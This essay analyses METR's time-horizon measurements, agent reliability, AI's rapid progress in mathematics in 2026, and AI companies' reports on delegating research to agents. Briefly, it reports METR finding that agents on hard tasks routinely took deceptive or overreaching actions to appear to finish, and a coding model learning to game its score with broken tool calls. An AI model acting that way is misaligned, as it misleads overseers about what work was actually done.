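Steps are awkward to count, since one step might be a keystroke or a whole file of code. In 2025, Ord proposed measuring a task by the time a person would need for it. His half-life model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. On a task that takes a person time *t*, the agent's success rate is

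S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The half-life *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The longest task it can finish with probability *p* has length *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

If *h* is 10 hours, the limit for 80% success is about 3.2 hours, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322. For 99% success, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, so the limit is just under nine minutes. For 99.9% success, it is 52 seconds.

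Under this model, the tasks an agent can finish 99% of the time are one sixty-ninth as long as those it can finish half the time, a gap of about six doublings. If task lengths double every seven months, agents would take about three and a half years to go from finishing a given task half the time to finishing it 99% of the time. If they double every 3.6 months, it would take 22 months. Users waiting for a dependable agent could be disappointed for that long even if agents weren't missing any particular ability.

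### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI can finish reliably. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Each must also be a coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as one-hour tasks rather than a single thousand-hour task.

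METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that each task typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version they studied, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

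Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR's staff review suspicious runs for cheating and fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, α reflects the agent's general skill and β is the steepness of the decline. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which *p* falls to 50% and 80%. Both are measured in human time, not the time the AI spends working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

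METR's human testers had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time. Because the time horizon compares AI with people who have not yet learned on the job, a model could reach a very long horizon and still lack the ability to learn on the job, which Patel thinks makes employees valuable.

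### Comparing the half-life model with METR's results

The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. In early 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 0.1. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for two OpenAI models from 2025.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
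|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

For Opus 4.6, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, more than three times the measured one. The prediction is based on the 50% horizon, which is very uncertain: Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But even if the 50% horizon were 5.3 hours, the measured 80% horizon would be only 0.22 times as long, still below the ratio the model predicts, so that uncertainty alone does not explain the gap.

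METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people equally long can evidently differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, whereas the half-life model assumes an agent is equally likely to fail at any of them.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to lower the ratio. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 60 hours on the other half, and follows Ord's formula exactly on each kind. Its average success rate is 80% on 1.4-hour tasks and 50% on 7.3-hour tasks. The ratio is 0.19, close to GPT-5's.

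The ratio would also be low if the risk of failure fell as a task went on, perhaps because agents make the choices most likely to cause failure early or fix some later mistakes. The two horizons alone aren't enough to tell this apart from a mixture of tasks.

Whatever the cause, the mismatch makes high reliability look further away. The next table compares the half-life model with METR's type of curve, drawn through the two readings for Opus 4.6.

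| Success rate required | Longest task under the half-life model | Longest task on the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

The last figure is unreliable because it extends the curve well beyond what the tests can support. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and faulty tasks would distort the result. For example, if the checking program wrongly rejected correct work on one task in a hundred, a perfect agent would score only 99%.

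On 48-hour tasks, which are four times as long as its 50% horizon, Opus 4.6 has about a 30% chance of success under the flatter S-shaped curve, compared with 6% under the half-life model. An agent like this succeeds surprisingly often on long tasks, even though it also fails surprisingly often on short ones. It suits work where someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the bad ones, but is poorly suited to work where every failure does serious damage.

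### Is reliability falling further behind?

The ratios in the first of those tables fall from 0.22 to 0.10, so newer models may be attempting much longer tasks without becoming reliable as quickly. In the nearly ten months between the releases of o3 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every three months and the 80% horizon about every five. This pattern would fit the forecast of disappointing near-term results fairly well.

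But there are good reasons to doubt it. METR changed its task suite between those measurements. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the speed of the trend, suggested that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures, and another replied that some METR staff thought so too. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar and expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend.

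Nguyen and Fithian give a more formal reason to doubt the apparent decline in the ratio between the two horizons. METR's main method fits a separate steepness, β, for each AI. The ratio is 2^(−1.39/β), so any error in β changes it. Nguyen and Fithian compared this method with one that gives all AIs the same β, testing both on results held back from the fitting. The shared-β method predicted better on 11 of 12 measures. Because that method assumes the same ratio for every model, the apparent decline may come from fitting too many separate curves to too little data.

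Nguyen and Fithian also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, even though the longer ones take a person 15 times as long. In this range, a small change in a model's success rate can therefore change its estimated horizon a lot. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 are in this range, at 20 and 25 minutes, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The evidence for low absolute reliability is thus much stronger than the evidence for a widening gap.

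### From seven-month to 3.6-month doublings

METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The report noted that the pace might have risen in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only a handful of recent models.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks. The new results, combined with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, gave the same doubling time of about seven months over the whole period. *METR Time Horizons* gives a much shorter doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

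The next major update came on November 20, 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on METR's tests of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the length of task AI can finish grows about tenfold a year.

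The two results are consistent. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra about seven months later. A 12-hour task length that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 46 hours in seven months, compared with only 24 hours at the older doubling time of seven months.

Growth in time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes may overstate AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the growth in the next generation of models probably reflected little improvement. This can't explain the recent rapid growth, because o3 and every later leading model had 50% horizons well above 30 minutes. In that range, tasks get harder for AI fairly steadily with each doubling of the time humans need.

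*METR Time Horizons* attributed much of the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large part of their computing power for it. Ord's work on the cost of reinforcement learning also suggested a slowdown. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 does not show one yet.

The faster trend may still be limited to certain fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had chosen both fields for improvement, and both suit reinforcement learning. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. AI could therefore have a horizon of a week in programming but only minutes in some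 other kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

A test becomes saturated when the best models pass so much of it that it no longer measures the differences between them. METR's test suite has been close to this point for most of 2026. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. The Time Horizon 1.1 update raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already called the larger suite nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

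The difficulty is partly statistical. If an agent passes about half of 31 long tasks, the standard error of its success rate is up to 9 percentage points. On the curve for Opus 4.6, doubling the task length lowers success by only about 10 points near the middle, so a 9-point error shifts the estimated horizon by almost a doubling. A 95% interval would then run from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6 is even wider on the upper side, because hardly any tasks were long enough to rule out a very high figure.

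By June, even METR's hardest tasks could not set an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5. When METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of them, it solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend.

The November suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. This eases the shortage of difficult tasks but makes the timings less certain, because most of the human times are now estimates. Measuring them would be very expensive, since four attempts at a task that takes a month of full-time work would occupy experts for 640 hours, and some attempts would fail.

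In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

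Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons of individual models because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error that grows with task length does not cancel out. For example, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's strongest engineers did the hardest tasks. If they did, the longest tasks would take a typical engineer longer than METR measured, and true growth would be faster than measured. Estimated times for very long tasks could introduce a similar error in either direction. The finding that horizons have been growing several-fold a year is reasonable to trust, but whether a particular model's horizon is 30 hours or 60 deserves much less weight.

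### Consistency from one attempt to the next

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random, which an employer would want to know. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. One always succeeds on the same half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt at any task. An employer can learn which tasks to give the first agent and stop checking the results. Somebody has to check all of the second agent's work, but five attempts at a task will produce at least one success 97% of the time.

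GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours lie between these extremes. If it succeeded half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a random task would be about 34%, compared with 3% for the coin-tossing agent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be about 66%, compared with 97%. Retrying helps much less than you would expect from GPT-5's average success rate, because GPT-5 keeps failing on the same tasks.

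In early 2026, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues proposed ways to directly measure four parts of reliability. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with small changes such as a reworded request. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its actual success, and safety is how much harm its failures do. The researchers tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

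These results support the pessimistic half of Patel's forecast more directly than METR's curves do, because they cover repeated attempts and varied requests. They also help explain how a model could impress people in demonstrations and then disappoint them at work. However, the tested models predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the results are a better guide to AI when Patel was writing than to AI in late 2026.

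Predictability may be the most valuable of the four for employers. An agent that fails on a fifth of its tasks can still save a lot of work if it flags nearly all of those failures, because a person has to deal only with the flagged tasks. If it presents every result with the same confidence, the person has to check them all.

### Agents that find and repair their own mistakes

The calculation of compounding errors assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but an agent can recover from mistakes. Programmers make mistakes constantly and still finish their programs because they fix code that fails to run or fails a test, and an agent can do the same. If it makes an error in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37% to about 90%. If it catches and repairs 99%, its chance rises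 to 99%.

Better checking can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can finish as much as better individual steps can, and reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards both. Time horizons of many hours would be hard to explain if agents couldn't fix their mistakes. A task that takes a person a week involves thousands of small decisions, and an agent that couldn't recover from errors would have to get nearly all of them right the first time.

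METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June supports this account. It found that agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code run faster. MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

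An agent can fix only the errors it can detect. METR noticed that Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions in difficult tasks. An agent that has misunderstood a request will test its work against that misunderstanding, so every test may pass, and checking each step more carefully will not help.

Agents also sometimes pass the check without doing the work. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them, so it has people review suspicious runs before counting them as successes. An employer would need a similar review, which would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

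The compounding argument is therefore strongest where errors stay hidden until the end, as in video editing, where mistakes may not be noticed until viewers stop watching. It has become much weaker in programming, where agents get an error message within seconds.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's results for the newest models show the same division. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. That task is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agent can tell whether an idea worked by checking the training time and the model's loss.

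Success is harder to recognise in other parts of research, such as choosing what to study. On a more open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR's November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement.

In one test, a model has to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff score the design. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal reports the same result but adds that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

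In another task, models scored philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a task of this kind in September to test Opus 5.5 on material from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). The dataset contains 951 critiques of written positions on subjects such as ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Experts rated each critique on several qualities, including how central the point it attacked was to the position, how strongly it attacked that point, and whether its claims were correct. A model reads a position and its critiques, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

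A critique can be clear and correct but attack a minor point, so rating it requires judging what matters in an argument as well as what is true. Researchers make a similar judgment when they decide which problem with an experiment is serious enough to deal with first. No program can check the answer, though, and an unusual rating from the model could be a mistake or an insight that the experts missed.

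If judgement is a separate ability that training on checkable tasks barely improves, weak judgement could delay any rapid phase by holding back research and office work for years, even while programming horizons keep doubling. If judgement improves along with everything else but lags behind, the delay might be a year or two. The modest evidence so far favours the second possibility. Models' scores on the dataset of arguments rose in line with their general capabilities, and the designs for evaluations went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year.

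But a handful of tasks cannot establish a rate of improvement. The distance between ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" is unknown, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them as METR does from hours. In Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. The article quotes no forecast from Kapoor.

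## Mathematics, a field where AI progress was slow and then fast

A program can often check whether a mathematical answer is right. Progress in mathematics shortened Patel's forecast in 2026 more than anything else did. In about three years, AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for more than a century.

### From arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis

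In 2023 people mocked the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers, as djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in a contest for the world's best school students. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), few mathematicians had expected this so soon. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so success on them didn't guarantee success in research.

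Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was cautious for this reason. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from before the breakthroughs of 2026, he said the open problems AI had solved were at the level of a middling or easy Olympiad problem. He doubted that the models raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, and thought they were weak in number theory and algebraic geometry, where writing code often doesn't help.

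Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with checkable answers, shows how fast this changed. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and at that point Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counted only nine of the 48 problems that any model had ever solved. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

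By then AI was also solving problems with no known answer. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper on the disproof to one of the field's top journals.

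On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI called much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the effort cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

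Four weeks later, OpenAI released papers on 372 more open problems. One paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The October paper proved that none of these zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the line. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic settled the hypothesis itself, working with internal Claude models.

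djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to December 2026. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent pace is 16 times the old record.

### How often does AI fail?

A list of solved problems leaves out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". To measure a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. These scores may be too low because the models had to write their proofs in a form that a computer can check, which can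 take more work than finding the argument.

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release accounted for many of these.

OpenAI did give a total for that release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 of them, or 9%. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal in research mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate that computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still very cheap for research of this quality.

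A success rate of 9% is compatible with a revolution in the field, because a famous problem stays open only if the best mathematicians who tried it failed. A model slightly worse than they are will solve almost none of these problems, while one that is slightly better, or that just keeps trying for much longer, can solve many at once. So even steady improvement would produce almost no solutions for years and then many in a short time.

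### Why mathematics moved so fast

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in steps basic enough for a computer to verify. This automatic checking makes rare successes useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. With 5,000 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the checker identifies the correct proof. Without the checker, somebody would have to read thousands of plausible but wrong proofs.

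Until 2026, translating proofs into formal language was slow work for experts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly that changed. In May, a Meta project to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours to formalise. Agents can now check their own long arguments, which removes much of the reliability problem.

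Problems with checkable answers are also good practice material for reinforcement learning. In an interview with Patel (2025), Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that this kind of training could produce expert performance given the right feedback, but that this had really been shown only in competitive programming and mathematics so far. Mathematics has a huge supply of suitable problems, whereas in consulting people have to write and grade the exercises. A formal statement can serve as an exercise even if nobody knows whether it is true, because the model can try to prove either the statement or its negation.

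The agents were also persistent. According to OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes effort, quoted by Willison, they wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent each other 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. If a million tokens correspond to an hour or two of human work, as Ord guessed, that is roughly 65 to 130 years of full-time work. Few mathematicians would spend a career on one problem they might never solve, and no group of a hundred mathematicians could coordinate so closely for a year.

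The models' knowledge of many fields also helped. Patel once asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models with such knowledge didn't connect ideas across fields to make discoveries. Models now do this routinely. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found this trick, and two papers that relied on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

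### Progress without learning on the job

None of this required a model that learns from experience the way a mathematician does over a career. That counts against any version of the bottleneck argument in which AI needs continual learning to do the most intellectually difficult work. But Patel's argument was about jobs, and most jobs require much more learning on the job than mathematics does. Everything relevant to a conjecture is in its statement and in published papers, so a new mathematician doesn't need to spend months learning someone's preferences to work on it.

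Mathematics is also unusually well suited to learning from notes. The notes that Zhang and colleagues studied went wrong partly because they didn't say when a lesson applied. A theorem has to state its conditions, and once a computer has checked the proof, later agents can rely on it without knowing how anybody found it. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite its result on the Riemann hypothesis. An editor can't state a lesson about pacing that exactly or have a computer check it.

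This may also explain why Litt was too pessimistic. Litt thought the biggest obstacle to automating mathematical research was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. But the famous problems were solved when METR's estimates of the task length public models could handle were still around a working week. Thousands of agents that build on each other's lemmas can probably split six months of work into pieces that a single agent can finish.

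The bottleneck argument therefore still applies to work that depends on local knowledge, but it no longer supports expecting a slow phase in every field. AI progress in mathematics sped up when progress in video editing had barely begun to, so the change from slow to fast can happen at different times in different fields.

### Patel's case that AI research comes next

In November 2026 Patel argued that AI research would follow the same course as mathematics and then speed up progress in everything else. Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things and value a conjecture mainly for the theories it might inspire, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. The past 15 years of AI progress have needed little new theory.

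In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas. A training method that lowers a model's loss, by contrast, is useful as soon as it works, even if no one understands why.

Patel also argues that much AI progress has come from combining known ideas, as with the transformer. Well before 2017, researchers had identified attention, a mechanism that lets a model draw on any earlier part of a text, as a way to pass information across long sequences and process more of them in parallel during training. Other components were already in use too, such as the shortcut connections between layers that had made very deep image-recognition networks trainable. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, combined such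 components and dropped the older ones that processed text one word at a time. An AI system that had read every paper and kept trying combinations could plausibly have tried this one sooner.

The analogy with mathematics is weakest when it comes to testing ideas. Checking a proof takes almost no effort compared with finding it, but checking a training method requires training a model. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is worth having. If each test costs $1,000, finding a good idea costs about $1 million, which is easily affordable. If the benefit shows up only in large runs, as much of the transformer's did, and each run costs $1 million, the cost rises to $1 billion. Persistence is worth much less in the second case, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the remaining good ideas can be recognized only in large runs.

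### Proof is only part of mathematics

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Toby Ord doubts that automating proof means automating mathematics. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra in the past 40 years, and each time mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord expects this to happen again, because someone still has to invent new fields, such as probability theory, and decide which questions to ask.

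Ord's argument about questions rests partly on how many possible statements there are. A single line of a journal page can hold more different statements than there are particles in the observable universe, or about 10⁸⁰. A machine that proved a million statements a second until the last stars burned out, in perhaps 100 trillion years, would get through only about 3 × 10²⁷ of them. So a mathematician has to find the important questions while looking at almost none of the others. Ord points out that a yes-or-no question already contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. People had asked the Navier–Stokes and Riemann questions long before AI answered them.

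Ord wrote this in August 2026, before either solution, but neither one weakens the argument. Ord saw little evidence either way about whether AI could ask good questions, and noted that developers have no good reward signal for training it to do so.

Patel replied that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any of these abilities. For AI research, this reply is stronger than it sounds, because the main question is already known: how to get a better model from the same computing power. Some of Ord's problem remains, since a researcher still has to choose among countless possible changes to a training method, most of them useless. But a change that lowers the loss slightly gives the researcher a hint about where to look next, whereas a failed proof may give none.

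Patel conceded more to Ord than the evidence required when he accepted that AI's success leaned toward parts of mathematics where results are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples. The famous results of the summer gave that impression, but those of the autumn did not.

| Problem | Announced in 2026 | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | May | Construction that disproves the conjecture |
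| Jacobian conjecture | July | Counterexample |
| Navier–Stokes | September | Proof that smooth flow can break down |
| Limit on the Riemann zeros | October | General proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | General proof |

djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. AI can therefore build long general arguments as well as search for unusual objects. That removes one reason to think its success in mathematics is too narrow to carry over, but it doesn't answer Ord's objection, since people had chosen the statements in both cases.

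### Is choosing the metric the hard part?

Cindy Wu's objection applies more directly to AI research. In a post that Patel discussed in his replies to critics, Wu argued that before a system can improve a score, somebody has to define one that it can't game. Wu calls turning a vague aim into a measurable target, and building the data and practice environments behind it, "most of the game of making AGI". Cursor's Composer model, for example, learned to make broken tool calls because its score ignored them.

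In mathematics the goal is usually easy to define, unlike a goal such as building a good video editor. OpenAI's formal statement of its October result on the Riemann zeros is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for proving the wrong thing.

Patel replied that AI research does have such targets, beginning with the loss on unseen text, which pretraining is meant to lower. Other tests would work for any kind of AI, such as how many open mathematical problems it can solve, or how quickly a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel also argued that good learning methods are general. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. Developers first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple programming, and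 the method then proved useful elsewhere. On data, Patel cited his study with Han and said that AI researchers make most such improvements themselves.

This reply is convincing for pretraining. A method that improves several unrelated measures at once is probably a real advance, since a trick that exploits one measure is unlikely to improve the others. The reply is less convincing for the work that comes after pretraining, where Patel's own example supports Wu's view. GPT-6 did extremely well on nearly every measure its developers could define, but it still couldn't edit Patel's videos. METR's tests also support Wu's view, since models were still poor at designing evaluations, which is close to the skill Wu has in mind.

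Patel's argument doesn't depend on every gain carrying over, though. GPT-6 is still narrow, but it is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, including things nobody measured. If automated research produced another improvement of that size in a year, much of it would probably spread in the same way. Wu's objection is therefore a stronger reason to expect uneven progress than slow progress. The companies' own records are better evidence than an analogy with mathematics of how much AI is already speeding up this research.

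### Fields with slower or vaguer feedback

Mathematics is a single case, and people are discussing it because AI progress there was so fast. It therefore can't show how often other fields will follow the same pattern, but it does show that a poor record one year is weak evidence about the next. Litt's description of the models was reasonable when he gave it, and within a year they had produced historic results in number theory, one of the areas where he had called them weak. Gaps in the models' performance between branches of mathematics closed quickly, even where writing code was little help. But all those branches share the same standard of proof, so this is weaker evidence about fields without such a standard.

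Slow feedback causes different problems from vague feedback. In laboratory science the result may be clear enough, but *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* points out that researchers have to mix reagents, grow cells and wait. The Navier–Stokes agents needed 88 hours, and a cell culture that takes a week would not have produced any results in that time. More agents can plan better experiments, but they also need more laboratories, and they can't make the cells grow faster. Progress in laboratory science could still speed up considerably if better planning prevents many failed experiments, or if simulations become accurate enough to replace some experiments.

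An AI can edit a video a thousand different ways in an afternoon, but it has no automatic way to check which version is best. The only tests are the editor's judgement and the audience's reaction, and the audience sees only one version. Speed therefore matters much less than whether the AI can learn a particular person's taste from a few remarks, and success in mathematics provides almost no evidence about that.

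## Records from inside AI companies' own research

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of their research they give to their own models and how well the models do it. These figures help show whether agents can do real work, which comes with unclear instructions and local details that benchmarks mostly leave out. They also help test the forecast of rapid advances later, because Patel now expects those to start when AI speeds up AI development.

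### How often agents finish what researchers give them

In *Research acceleration*, a post dated September 6, 2026, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had done what its researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, by its estimate, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

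Leaving out the uncertain cases probably inflates the agents' success rates. A classifier can often detect whether code ran, but judging whether an experiment was worth doing is much harder. The success rates therefore mostly measure the part of research that is easy to check.

OpenAI followed this on November 18 with a second *Research acceleration* post (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". By then agents were finishing 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving complex inference code, the software that runs a trained model efficiently on large numbers of chips.

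This spread limits how much time the agents save. If a team's work were split equally between these two kinds, agents would do 52% of it, and inference code would make up nearly four fifths of the rest. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of people's time in its own research.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They presumably keep the ones they expect an agent to fail, so agents would do worse than 46% on a random sample of research tasks. But as agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which can lower their success rate. For example, an agent that completes 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones will succeed 60% of the time if researchers give it only routine tasks, but 40% of the time if half of them are difficult. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over the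 year, so the rise from 23% to 46% probably understates how much the agents improved.

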